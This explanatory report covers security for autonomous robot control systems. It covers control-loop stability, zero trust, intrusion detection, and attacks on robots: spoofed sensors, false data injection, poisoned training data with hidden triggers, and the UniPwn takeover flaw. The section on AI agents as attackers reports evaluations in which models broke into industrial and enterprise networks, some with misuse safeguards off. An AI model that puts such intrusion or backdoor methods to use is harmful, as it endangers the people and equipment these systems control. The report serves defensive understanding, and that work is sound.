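# Zero Trust and AI-Based Threat Detection for Autonomous Robot Control Systems

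## What does a robot's control system do, and what counts as keeping it stable?

An autonomous robot, such as a warehouse cart, delivery drone or self-driving car, senses its surroundings, works out how to move and then moves, without a person steering it. Engineers class these robots, along with power grids and chemical plants, as cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and change a physical process. The computers and networks that run such equipment are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology of an office. A break-in on an office network usually results in lost or stolen data, but an intruder on an OT network may be able to move physical equipment.

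Proposals for protecting autonomous robots rely heavily on two ideas. Zero trust is a security design in which the system explicitly authorises each access, rather than trusting a user, device or message because of its place on the network. AI-based threat detection uses machine learning to look for signs of attack in network traffic and in the robot's physical behaviour. Whether either one keeps a robot under control depends on what "under control" means, and that depends on how the robot steers itself.

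### One turn of the control loop

A robot stays on course by repeating a short cycle of measuring, estimating, deciding and acting, which engineers call the control loop. If a wheeled robot drives down a warehouse aisle at 1 metre per second and runs the loop 10 times a second, it travels 10 centimetres in each cycle.

The cycle begins with sensors, here wheel encoders that count rotations and a laser scanner that measures the distance to the shelves. Neither measures the robot's position directly, so a state estimator combines their readings with a model of the robot's motion to estimate it. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, splits this job between two systems, according to its *Navigation Concepts*. Odometry adds up the robot's own movements to give a smooth position estimate that slowly drifts. A global positioning system, which might match laser scans against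 a map, corrects the drift.

Suppose the last estimate put the robot 5.00 metres down the aisle. The measured wheel speed is 1 metre per second, so the model predicts 5.10 metres for the next cycle. The laser scan gives 5.15. The residual is the difference between the sensor reading and the prediction, here 5 centimetres. Because every reading contains some noise, the estimator corrects its prediction by only a fixed share of the residual, 0.2 in this robot, and arrives at 5.11 metres.

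A planner then searches a costmap, a grid of the floor whose cells are marked as free, occupied, unknown or close to an obstacle, and computes a path to the goal. A controller works out what velocity will keep the robot on that path and sends it as a command. The controller has to produce a new command every cycle, while the planner can take longer. The software nearest the motors runs last. One example is ROS's *diff_drive_controller*, a standard component for robots that steer by turning their left and right wheels at different speeds. It converts the velocity command for the robot's body into commands for the wheels. It also computes odometry from the wheels' feedback and sends it back to the estimator, which closes the loop.

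### Where the network comes in

These stages are usually separate programs that pass their results along as messages. Much of the field uses ROS 2, a robot software framework, to do this. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes its building blocks. A node is a program or part of one. Most nodes communicate through topics, which are named channels. For example, the laser driver publishes scans on one topic, and any node that needs scans subscribes to it. Nodes use services for questions that need an answer, and actions for long tasks such as "drive to bay 14". Actions report progress and can be cancelled. Underneath, ROS 2 uses DDS, a messaging standard also used in military and financial systems. The newest version of ROS 2, Lyrical Luth, appeared in May 2026. It still uses a DDS product by default, according to *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth and 11 Years of Fast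 DDS*, published by eProsima, which makes that product. ROS's *Release Lyrical Luth* now also lists Zenoh, an alternative to DDS, in the top tier of support.

A node's code is the same whether its messages stay inside one process or travel to another computer. This is convenient for developers, but it means that a diagram of the control loop doesn't show which messages cross a network. The estimator's output might reach the controller through one computer's memory or over the warehouse Wi-Fi, and the goals may come from a fleet server. Topics are also anonymous by design, so a developer can watch the traffic on one by subscribing to it, without changing anything else. The first version of ROS had no built-in security. ROS 2 offers authentication, encryption and rules about who may communicate about what, but Macenski and colleagues write that designers configure these to meet their needs.

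Messages also take time to arrive. ROS 2 components run asynchronously, each at its own pace, and Macenski and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to guarantee when a computation will finish. If a position reading arrives a tenth of a second late, it places the warehouse robot 10 centimetres behind its actual position, while the same delay would hardly matter in an office application.

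### Stability

A system is stable if bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations, which die away when the disturbance ends. The warehouse robot's estimator shows what this involves. Write e(k) for the error in the estimate after cycle k, and d(k) for the error in that cycle's sensor reading. The new estimate is four-fifths prediction and one-fifth reading, so if the wheels measure speed perfectly,

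e(k) = 0.8 · e(k−1) + 0.2 · d(k)

If the robot starts with a position estimate that is 50 centimetres wrong and then receives accurate readings, the error falls to 40 centimetres, then 32, then 26, and is about 5 after one second. If the correction is switched off and the wheel speed readings are 1% too high, the error grows by a centimetre every second, without limit, and reaches 36 metres in an hour. The system is then unstable, because a small, bounded fault has an unbounded effect. With the correction back on, the same fault leaves an error that settles at 4 millimetres.

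Control theorists have a general form of this idea, input-to-state stability, which the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, as Grüne (2004) notes in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*. The definition, which Sontag sets out in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, is one inequality:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(‖u‖∞)

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t, measured as a deviation from where it should be, and the bars give its size. The initial deviation is x₀. The disturbance is u, and ‖u‖∞ is the largest size it has reached so far. The function β bounds the effect of the initial deviation. It grows with that deviation and shrinks to zero over time. The function γ, called the gain, bounds the effect of the disturbance. It is zero when there is no disturbance and rises as the disturbance grows. A system is input-to-state stable if there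 are such functions β and γ for which the inequality holds from every starting point and under every bounded disturbance. For the estimator, β after k cycles is 0.8ᵏ times the initial error and γ is the largest sensor error, so the error in the estimate never exceeds the sum of the two.

A simpler test is to check that the system returns to its course when left alone. That is enough for linear systems, such as this estimator, but not for nonlinear ones, and most robots are nonlinear. Sontag gives the example ẋ = −arctan(x) + u, where ẋ is the rate at which x changes and u is a disturbance. Without a disturbance, x always returns to zero. But the restoring pull can never exceed about 1.57, so a steady push of 2 drives x away without limit. A motor with limited force can be overpowered in much the same way. Another of Sontag's examples is a robot arm that swings and extends under a standard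 tracking controller. The arm settles at any fixed target, but certain moving targets, all within bounds, set off what he calls "nonlinear resonance", and its motion grows without limit. Tests that used only fixed targets would miss this problem. Faults seldom produce such a sequence of targets, but an attacker could search for one.

The definition is useful for a robot made of many parts because a chain of input-to-state stable systems, each feeding the next, is itself input-to-state stable. In a control loop, where the output feeds back into the input, the gains must also be small enough that a deviation does not grow each time it goes around.

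### Safety, availability and performance

Stability doesn't guarantee that errors stay small enough to be safe, because the inequality requires only that a gain exist and sets no limit on its size. Suppose the warehouse robot's laser system develops a constant error and reports every position 50 centimetres too short. The error in the estimate rises towards 50 centimetres and stays there. The estimator still counts as stable, because the error is bounded and would die away if the readings recovered. But if the robot is instructed to stop 30 centimetres before a rack, it will hit the rack.

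That is a failure of safety, which means that the machine does no harm. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes safety from stability mathematically. Stability involves driving a system to a point, whereas safety means never leaving a safe set. A function h(x) describes the set, and is zero or positive wherever the state is acceptable and negative elsewhere. For the warehouse robot, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The robot is safe if h starts at zero or above and never goes negative. In well-behaved cases, it is enough that h is not decreasing whenever it equals zero. The definition covers only the harms that somebody wrote into h. It also refers to the true state, but a robot can compute h only from its estimate of that state. If the estimate is half a metre off, the computed h can be well above zero when the robot hits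 something.

A robot can also be safe without being stable. A drone that drifts steadily out over an empty sea harms nobody while its battery lasts, even though its deviation keeps growing.

Two further properties, availability and performance, matter to whoever pays for the robot. Availability means that the robot keeps working, and performance means that it follows its path closely. A robot that weaves 20 centimetres either side of its line may be stable, safe and available but still do its job poorly. Defences often improve one of these properties by weakening another. A rule that halts the robot at every doubtful message protects people in the aisle but reduces availability, and it lets an attacker who only wants to stop work in the warehouse do so by sending doubtful messages.

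### Stopping is not always safe

Stopping is a sensible response to most problems for a wheeled robot. The ROS diff_drive_controller stops the robot automatically when no command arrives for half a second, the default limit. In that time the warehouse robot misses five cycles and travels 50 centimetres, and it then needs further distance to brake. Once stopped, it can stay still without an estimator, a network or a control loop.

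A drone with rotors has no such state. PX4, an open-source autopilot, responds to most failures by first putting the aircraft into Hold mode for a set delay, which gives the operator time to notice and step in, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. In Hold, a multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles, according to an older edition of the guide, *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*. To hover, the aircraft needs its sensors, estimator and controller to keep running many times a second, or it falls. The nearest equivalent of cutting a cart's power is the setting that the older guide calls Terminate, which turns off all controllers. A fixed-wing aircraft might then glide down, but a multicopter drops. Shutting the machine off when in doubt therefore suits the warehouse but can be the most dangerous response in the air, where the machine needs some part of its control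 loop that it can still rely on.

### From walls to zero trust

For decades the standard way to protect a network was to guard its edge. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares this perimeter model to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and a single guarded gate. A firewall screens traffic from outside, and whatever is already inside has free access. The model works tolerably while everything that belongs to the organisation stays in its own buildings, but an intruder who gets past the firewall meets few further barriers. In a warehouse protected this way, a tablet on the internal network might be able to send messages to every robot on the floor.

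John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the alternative "zero trust". In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) compared the typical corporate network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle. His main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a supplier of software to credit bureaus, who had access to client passwords and sold credit reports to criminals. The thefts continued for two years after Cummings left and exposed about 30,000 people. A firewall would not have stopped them, because the access looked legitimate. Kindervag proposed treating all network traffic as untrusted. He wanted organisations to secure every access wherever it comes from, give each user only the access the job requires, and inspect and log everything.

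The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was also arguing against reliance on network location by 2004. Google began its own redesign after a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Access at Google came to depend on the device and the user, with a check on every request, and an employee in the office had no more privilege than one in a coffee shop. The reference text is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request, on the assumption that an attacker is already on the network. A policy decision point makes each decision, and a policy enforcement point on the data path carries it out. The publication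 is mainly about offices, but it extends the idea from data to any resource, including actuators, the parts that make a machine move. It also calls for minimal delay from authentication, which is a stricter constraint for a control loop with a tenth of a second per cycle than for an employee opening a file.

### Intrusion detection

Zero trust controls who may send a message but cannot establish whether the message is true. A laser scanner with valid credentials passes every identity check even if its readings are off by 50 centimetres. This is one reason to add an intrusion detector, software that raises an alarm when traffic, software behaviour or physical behaviour suggests an attack. The simplest kind for the warehouse robot would compare each residual with a threshold, such as 10 centimetres. Machine-learning detectors look for subtler patterns.

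Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that set off an alarm. A detector that catches 190 attacks out of 200 has a detection rate of 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that set off an alarm. A lower threshold generally raises both rates, so either number means little without the other. The meaning of these rates also depends on what counts as a case. If the robot's detector makes a decision every cycle, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour.

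Neither number measures where the robot goes. When the laser system's 50-centimetre error first appears, the residual is 50 centimetres and the simple detector raises its alarm at once, which a test would count as a success. But the alarm alone doesn't change the robot's motion. If nothing else changes, the estimator keeps adding a fifth of each residual to its estimate, which moves the estimate towards the false reading. By the ninth cycle, the residual has dropped below the 10-centimetre threshold and the alarm stops, even though the estimate is now 43 centimetres wrong.

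## How can an attacker make a robot act wrongly?

The warehouse robot's 50-centimetre laser error was accidental. An attacker can cause the same kind of error deliberately and choose its size, direction and timing, even if all of the robot's software is working correctly.

### Breaking in and deceiving

Attackers can feed false data into a robot's control loop in two ways. They can break into a device, such as the robot's own computer, the fleet server or a tablet on the warehouse Wi-Fi, and send false messages from it. They can also give false input to a device they haven't broken into. For example, a fake satellite signal makes a receiver compute the wrong position even though its hardware and software are working correctly.

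A break-in usually leaves traces on a computer, such as an altered file or an unfamiliar login. Attestation is proof, usually from a hardware chip, that a device is the registered one and runs the approved software. It can expose some of these traces but not deception, because a receiver deceived by a false signal is still the registered device running the approved software. Deception can be detected when the receiver's readings disagree with another sensor or with the way the robot can physically move.

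Attacks also differ in reach. An attacker usually has to be near a laser scanner to dazzle it, and affects one robot or one place. Someone who breaks into a fleet server may be in another country and can affect every robot that takes orders from it.

| Where the falsehood enters | What the attacker falsifies | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Velocity commands, goals, stop messages | Break-in |
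| Sensor signals | Satellite signals, laser echoes, light that reaches a camera | Deception from nearby |
| Estimator inputs | Measurements on their way to the estimator | Break-in |
| Maps | Walls, racks, no-go zones | Break-in, often at a server |
| Learned perception | The appearance of objects | Deception from nearby |
| Training data | Example images and their labels | Tampering before the robot goes into service |
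| Software updates | Any program on the robot | Break-in at the supplier, or theft of its keys |

### Commands

The most direct way to make a robot move wrongly is to send it false commands. The warehouse robot's wheel controller acts on the latest velocity command it receives. Unless the designers have switched on ROS 2's security features, any program that can reach the velocity command topic can publish to it. If a compromised tablet publishes "turn left" while the real controller publishes "straight on", the robot follows whichever message arrived last.

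False goals take effect more slowly and are harder to notice. An attacker who controls the fleet server can send the robot to the wrong bay, and the robot will drive there accurately, with a stable control loop, a correct position estimate and every residual close to zero. Only someone who knows where the robot should have gone can detect the error.

An attacker can also record a genuine "drive forward" command and send it again a minute later. The command is still well-formed, and its digital signature still checks out unless the signature also covers the time or a running count. The attacker can also hold back genuine messages. The warehouse robot stops after half a second without commands, which may be all the attacker wants.

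### Sensor signals

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of origin. A nearby transmitter can therefore overpower them with imitations and make the receiver calculate a position the attacker chooses. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas did this to a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The false signals made the yacht appear to drift off course. When the crew corrected for this, the yacht turned while its electronic chart showed a straight course.

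Laser scanners, or lidar, measure distance by timing a pulse of light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the pulse travels out and back, so each nanosecond of delay adds about 15 centimetres to the measured distance. If an attacker sends a laser pulse that reaches the scanner 20 nanoseconds before the true echo, the scanner reports a surface 3 metres nearer than the real one. This phantom obstacle can make a robot brake or swerve. Hiding a real obstacle is more dangerous, because the robot may then drive into it.

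An attacker can blind a robot's camera with bright light or place projected or printed images in its view, which it records like anything else. Wheel encoders are much harder to spoof from a distance because they sit inside the machine. A robot with both sensors therefore has at least one source of data that an outsider cannot easily influence, though how much this protects the robot depends on how its estimator combines the readings.

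### The estimator

False data injection is an attack that feeds altered measurements or commands to a system in order to change its decisions. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving down the middle of its aisle, and an attacker on the network shifts every position reading 1 metre to the left. The estimator corrects its prediction by 0.2 of the residual, so the first false reading moves the estimate 20 centimetres to the left. The second adds a fifth of the remaining 80 centimetres, which brings the error to 36. It then grows to 49, 59 and, after five updates, 67 centimetres. After k updates it is

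e(k) = 1 − 0.8ᵏ metres

After five updates, or half a second, the robot is still on its line, but the estimate puts it two-thirds of a metre too far left, so the controller steers right. The wheel encoders measure this turn correctly, so the estimate follows the robot's movement but keeps its error, which continues to grow towards a full metre. The controller stops correcting when the estimate is back on the line, and by then the robot is a metre to the right of it. If the aisle leaves only 80 centimetres free on that side, the robot hits the racks before then. A supervisor's screen that displays the estimate would show the robot returning to its line.

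The robot might still avoid the crash. Its scanner measures the true distance to the racks, so a costmap that uses the scans directly would show them getting closer. The attacker would have to falsify those scans as well. An outdoor robot that follows a canal bank by satellite position may have no comparable backup.

Falsifying some inputs shifts the robot's position estimate more than falsifying others. If an attacker falsifies the wheel speed by half a metre per second but leaves the position readings alone, each prediction adds 5 centimetres of error. Each accurate position reading removes a fifth of the accumulated error, so the estimate settles 20 centimetres from the true position. The 50-centimetre laser error shifted the estimate by the full 50 centimetres. Giving less weight to the position readings would slow the laser attack but make the robot more vulnerable to false wheel speeds.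 An attacker who knows the weights can also choose false readings that keep each residual small enough to avoid an alarm.

### Maps

If an attacker shifts the stored map by a metre instead of altering the readings, the robot makes much the same error, but the error remains after a restart and spreads to every robot that downloads the map.

Live sensors limit the damage from a altered map in some places. If an attacker deletes a rack from the map, the robot's scanner still detects the rack. But a scanner that sweeps horizontally does not detect the drop at the edge of a loading dock. A no-go zone on the map may be all that keeps the robot away from that edge, and an attacker can delete the zone with a small change to one file.

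### Learned perception and its training data

Many robots use a neural network to tell a person from a pallet. The network has learned statistical patterns from labelled examples, and these are not always the patterns a person would rely on. An attacker can search for a printed design that changes the network's output but means nothing to a passer-by. The camera still transmits an accurate image, but the network misinterprets it. A second camera feeding the same network would not help much, because it would capture the same design. A laser scanner might help, since it would still detect an object the size of a person.

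An attacker who has a copy of the network can find such designs more easily, but they can stop working when the distance, angle or light changes. If a language model chooses the robot's actions, an attacker can also use written or spoken words as false input.

An attacker can poison a robot's training data long before the robot is put to work. Suppose a supplier trains a network on 10,000 photographs of warehouse floors, and an attacker adds 100 more that show obstacles marked with a small yellow square, all labelled "free floor". The network may learn to recognise ordinary obstacles but ignore any with the square. Researchers at New York University demonstrated this with road signs in 2017. Their network classified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit sign.

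Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem because no test photograph contains the square. Attestation doesn't reveal it either, because it checks that the robot runs the approved network, and the approved network is the poisoned one.

### Software updates

An update can replace any program on the robot, so whoever controls updates controls every stage. A well-designed robot installs an update only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. This protects the robot unless someone steals the signing key or breaks into the systems where the manufacturer builds its software. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) says attackers are likely to target credentials, cloud services and update channels as AI moves into robots and vehicles.

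Owners may not know about all of these connections. In 2025 it emerged that robots made by the Chinese company Unitree kept a continuous connection to the manufacturer's servers through a service called CloudSail. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) describes this connection as a potential back door that could operate without the operator's knowledge.

### Flaws in robots on the market

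On 20 September 2025, security researchers published UniPwn, a way to take complete control of Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* credits Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre with the discovery, and the researchers' own advisory, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), also credits Konstantin Severov.

The flaw was in the feature that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. An owner sends the network's details over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. An attacker could hide a command in those details, and the robot would run it with full administrator rights, according to *CVE-2025-35027* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Encryption on the link offered little protection because Unitree had written fixed keys into the software, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Expose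 UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections*. Anyone who extracted the keys could use them. Boston Dynamics' Spot, by contrast, has separate keys for each robot, according to Sabouri, so a key stolen from one does not work on the others.

A robot infected with UniPwn can also scan for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and take them over by itself. A firewall at the edge of the building would not stop this, since the infection never passes through it.

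Makris and colleagues first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. On 20 July, according to their advisory, the company indicated that a fix might take years. When they published, every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with current firmware still had the flaw. Unitree then replied that it had completed most of the fixes and would release updates soon, Particle.news reported. By then, laboratories, universities and some police departments were using its robots. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 7.3 out of 10, which counts as high.

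UniPwn is a demonstration by researchers, not an attack in the field, but it is stronger evidence than many laboratory results because it worked on robots as the manufacturer sold them. It gave the researchers control of the robot's computer. An attacker with that control can falsify anything the computer handles, from sensor readings to motor commands.

How quickly false sensor data causes harm depends on the type of robot. Sabouri's survey of 130 publications on remotely operated four-legged robots compares these robots with other types. A walking robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, which a wheeled robot doesn't need to do. Sabouri estimates that false sensor data can destabilise a walking robot in under 50 milliseconds, a drone in 50 to 500 milliseconds, and a wheeled robot in more than 500. Fifty milliseconds is half of one cycle of the warehouse robot's loop.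 A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second carries about 225 joules, enough to injure someone severely.

Remote operation also makes the operator a target. Sabouri divides attacks into six layers: perception, the operator's virtual-reality headset, the communication link, control signals, localisation and the network. An attacker who delays the headset's picture by more than about 20 milliseconds can make the operator feel sick. A mildly sick operator might still control a wheeled robot but could topple a walking one on difficult ground.

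These figures are rough. Only 15 of the survey's sources tested anything on four-legged robots, most of the others come from related fields such as drones and self-driving cars, and the tolerance times are broad ratings rather than measurements. Sabouri writes that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a robot miss a step on stairs and fall, yet gives 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for handheld control. A delay that short should matter only where the timing of each step depends on the link, because a robot that balances using its own computer can tolerate a longer delay.

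Sabouri finds that defences are much more mature for some layers than for others. On a nine-point scale of technical readiness, protections for communication score 7 to 9, which means they work in the field. Defences for perception and for the operator score 3 to 5 and are largely experimental. Robot owners can therefore buy established protection against attackers who tamper with messages, but much less against those who deceive sensors.

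### Attacks in the field

Airline crews have regularly reported false satellite positions near war zones since 2023, so intact receivers are now being deceived outside demonstrations. However, the best-known attacks with physical effects were break-ins at industrial sites.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, infected the controllers of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It sent the centrifuges false commands that changed their speeds and damaged many of them. It also falsified the measurements sent back to the control room, so the operators saw normal readings and had no reason to step in.

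In December 2015, a Russian military hacking group known as Sandworm cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The attackers took over the workstations that electricity companies used to control their substations, then used those workstations to open circuit breakers. The breakers worked as designed, responding to valid commands from their usual source, as the warehouse robot would if someone took over its fleet server.

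Small Wars Journal (2026) traces Sandworm's work over the following decade through Industroyer and Industroyer2, two malicious programs for attacking power grids. It describes the group's growing ability to learn how a target is built, establish itself in the layers that manage it, and cause physical effects while concealing them. Such knowledge used to be scarce, so an intruder who got into a plant's office network might still not know how to operate its pumps.

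### AI agents as attackers

AI agents, which use a model to plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, can now acquire much of that knowledge as they go. In October 2026, Booz Allen, a US defence contractor that also sells cyber defence, reported tests of such agents in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. One attack got from the perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

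Townsend counts the 16 minutes as the time the agent took to reach the control network, while Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, also includes the manipulation of equipment. Either way, the agent could finish before an on-call engineer had driven to the site.

The measured time began only after the perimeter had been breached, so it excludes the initial break-in. The test also took place in a laboratory. In a working plant, staff might notice a machine moving at the wrong time, and a mistake by the agent could shut down the equipment it was trying to control.

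Attackers may not need the most capable model. Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished the task. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, then closed the gap between Mythos and other models.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on its Zero Energy range, a simulated company network with strong security controls. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models got in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

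GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

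The test left out a good deal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main omissions:

- Automated controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection or stay inside.
- The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems, real users or internet access. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.
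- A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, although they still had no login credentials.
- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so members of the public would not get the same help from the released model.

The test also left out moving machinery, which matters for robots. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as an "enterprise network". The institute does have a simulated industrial control system, called Cooling Tower. Earlier in 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to solve it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

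The lack of safeguards is less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. In 2025, such models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's internal tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

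AI models still fail against some targets. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's success rate on the "Hard" challenges as 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite".

The Booz Allen and AI Security Institute results concern network intrusion, not false satellite signals or printed patterns. They make the compromised warehouse tablet a more likely starting point for an attack. Limiting what that tablet can reach also becomes more important, because an agent that starts there may need only minutes to find a route to the robots.

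## How is zero trust built into a robot or a fleet?

Under zero trust, a warehouse robot would itself reject commands from a compromised tablet on the internal Wi-Fi, because nobody has authorised the tablet to control the robot's wheels.

### NIST's seven tenets

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets in *Zero Trust Architecture*. An organisation that follows them:

1. treats every data source and computing service as a resource to protect, including systems that send instructions to actuators
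2. secures all communication, wherever on the network it takes place
3. grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the fewest privileges the task needs
4. bases access on a changing policy that considers the state of the requester and its device, and may also consider their behaviour
5. monitors the security of all its devices and trusts none of them automatically
6. authenticates and authorises strictly before it allows access, and keeps reassessing during the session
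7. collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve security

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal and accept that an organisation may not achieve all of them in full. They also allow the check on a requester to have happened "sometime recently", rather than immediately before each transaction. A controller that sends ten commands a second can therefore pass one full check when it connects and send its commands under that approval. However, the approval can outlast the conditions that justified it.

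The policy decision point has two parts. The policy engine decides whether to grant, refuse or withdraw access, based on the organisation's rules and information such as device records, activity logs and threat reports. The policy administrator then instructs the policy enforcement point to open or close the connection.

Everything behind an enforcement point forms an "implicit trust zone", which Rose and colleagues compare to an airport boarding area, where all passengers are trusted equally once they have been screened. If the warehouse robot's only enforcement point is at its Wi-Fi connection, the whole robot is an implicit trust zone, and a malicious camera driver on it could send commands to the wheels unchecked. The remedy is to make the zone as small as possible, here by checking commands just before they reach the wheel controller.

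### From the controller to the wheels

Suppose the warehouse robot's controller runs on a computer beside the aisle and sends velocity commands over Wi-Fi to the wheel controller on the robot. Both computers must prove their identities before the first command moves a wheel.

A robot can prove which software it started with through attestation, typically using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds a secret key and never releases it. As the robot's computer starts up, it calculates a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each piece of software before running it, and records the hashes in the chip. A verifier elsewhere on the network then sends a random number. The chip signs that number together with the recorded hashes, and the verifier compares the hashes with those of the approved software. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents an attacker from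 reusing an old response. But the hashes only describe the software at start-up. If an attacker later takes over a running program without altering any of the measured files, a fresh attestation gives the same result.

The next steps can use DDS-Security, the security standard for the messaging layer under ROS 2. It defines authentication, access control, cryptography, logging and data tagging, but not attestation, which designers have to add separately. ROS 2 adopts only the first three, according to *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The SROS2 tools create the necessary keys and files.

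For authentication, the controller and the wheel controller each have a private key and a certificate that ties the matching public key to a name. A certificate authority, usually run by the robots' owner, signs the certificates. When the two programs connect, each checks the other's certificate and verifies that the other program holds the matching private key.

The ROS 2 design page on DDS-Security describes two more signed files, which determine whether a program may publish the command. A governance file sets rules for the whole messaging domain, such as whether outsiders may join. A permissions file lists the topics on which a program may publish or subscribe. The controller's permissions file allows it to publish velocity commands, and the wheel controller's allows it to receive them. The tablet might have permission to read only battery levels.

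In NIST's terms, the DDS software on the robot acts as both decision point and enforcement point. When the controller connects, the software decides whether to allow it by comparing the signed permissions with the requested topic. It then enforces that decision by checking a code on every message, which the sender computes from the message and a shared key. The tablet has no key for the topic, so if it publishes "turn left", the robot discards the message. The robot also discards a genuine command that an attacker has altered on its way through the Wi-Fi, because the code no longer matches.

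No central server takes part in this decision. This suits a robot that drives in and out of radio coverage, because the robot carries everything it needs to recognise its controller. But the owner cannot withdraw a permission just by changing an entry on a server.

The last step is logging, which SROS2 did not provide when Deng and colleagues examined it. Because topics are anonymous, an owner who found a crashed robot would have had trouble working out which device sent the command that caused the crash.

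### Weaknesses in ROS 2's security tools

Deng and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls one robot in a fleet but cannot forge certificates or break encryption. Zero trust is meant for this situation, where the attacker is already inside and holds genuine credentials. The team extracted the communication functions from more than 500,000 lines of ROS 2 code and turned them into a formal model. They then used a model checker, a program that works through a model's possible states, to look for violations of a list of security requirements. They found four weaknesses, each present in all three ROS 2 versions they examined.

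Two flaws concern permissions that the owner has withdrawn. SROS2 replaced the old permissions file on the robot but left its signature valid, so a compromised robot could keep a copy and go on using it. DDS read the permissions only when a program joined the network, so a program that never restarted kept its old access even after the file was replaced.

The other two leak information. Under the default settings, the way messages were signed left their senders and recipients visible, so an eavesdropper could map which programs communicated. Many permissions files in official ROS 2 sample projects also contained plain-text details about other programs' access, and developers who copied the samples reproduced the leak in their own projects.

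The team showed the possible consequences in simulations built from Open Robotics' demonstrations. In an airport, a compromised cleaning robot kept access to the automatic doors in areas it had finished cleaning, and closed them on other robots. On a campus, a compromised robot kept the right to publish another robot's position. It sent false positions more often than the other robot sent true ones, so the fleet's planner calculated a route from the wrong starting point. The other robot followed that route from its actual position and hit obstacles.

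A physical test with three TurtleBot3 robots, small wheeled machines common in research, gave similar results. The attacked robot crashed into walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off, but stopped when it was on because its sensor readings conflicted with its orders. The attacker could still halt the work, but this onboard check prevented collisions after the access controls had failed.

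ROS 2's maintainers acknowledged the findings. By the time the paper appeared, they had documented how to revoke certificates by hand, though Deng and colleagues noted that a complete, automated solution did not yet exist. According to Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, the resulting feature lets owners give each program a list of certificates to reject, starting with the Humble version of ROS 2, released in 2022. If the owner revokes a stolen certificate while a robot is out of range, that robot will keep accepting it until it receives the updated list.

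Deng and colleagues doubted that owners could fully close the two permission gaps, because an owner cannot constantly check the settings of every robot over an unreliable network. In their alternative, the sender controls access by encrypting each message so that only recipients with current permission can read it. It works as a separate library and requires no changes to ROS 2.

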